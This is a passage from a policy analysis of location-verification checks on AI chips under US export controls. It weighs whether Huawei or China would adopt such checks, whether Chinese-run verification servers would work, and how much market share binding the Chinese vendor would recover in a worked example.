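If Huawei's chips carried the same checks, the last difference between the vendors in the example would disappear and A would return to 80 percent. However, no supply-chain rule can make Huawei add them. BIS said in May 2025 that Huawei had probably developed or made its Ascend chips in violation of US export controls, which gives BIS grounds to penalise buyers, but it cannot use that power to dictate what Huawei builds into its chips.

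Beijing has little reason to adopt the American checks voluntarily, since they are meant to keep chips out of China and Huawei could benefit from being the one large vendor without them. China might be more interested in an agreement in which both countries limited certain uses of AI and verified each other's compliance. But that would require checks on chips inside the United States and China, which the Chip Security Act does not cover. Location data alone would also reveal little about how either country was using its chips, so the two governments would probably need workload reports, which buyers are likely to resist more than location checks.

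China could instead help to run the servers without putting the feature in Huawei's chips. Some non-aligned buyers might then worry less about American surveillance. The US government would worry that a Chinese-run server in Malaysia could report a false delay to hide that an Nvidia chip was in Shenzhen. Requiring two other operators to agree would limit that risk, but China could still learn roughly where other countries kept their accelerators.

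Market share alone would not justify a large concession to get Beijing's agreement. In the example, binding the Chinese vendor recovers only 1.4 points for A, and nothing while that vendor cannot make more chips. The potential gain would grow if Huawei became able to export in volume around 2030, but China would then also give up more by agreeing.
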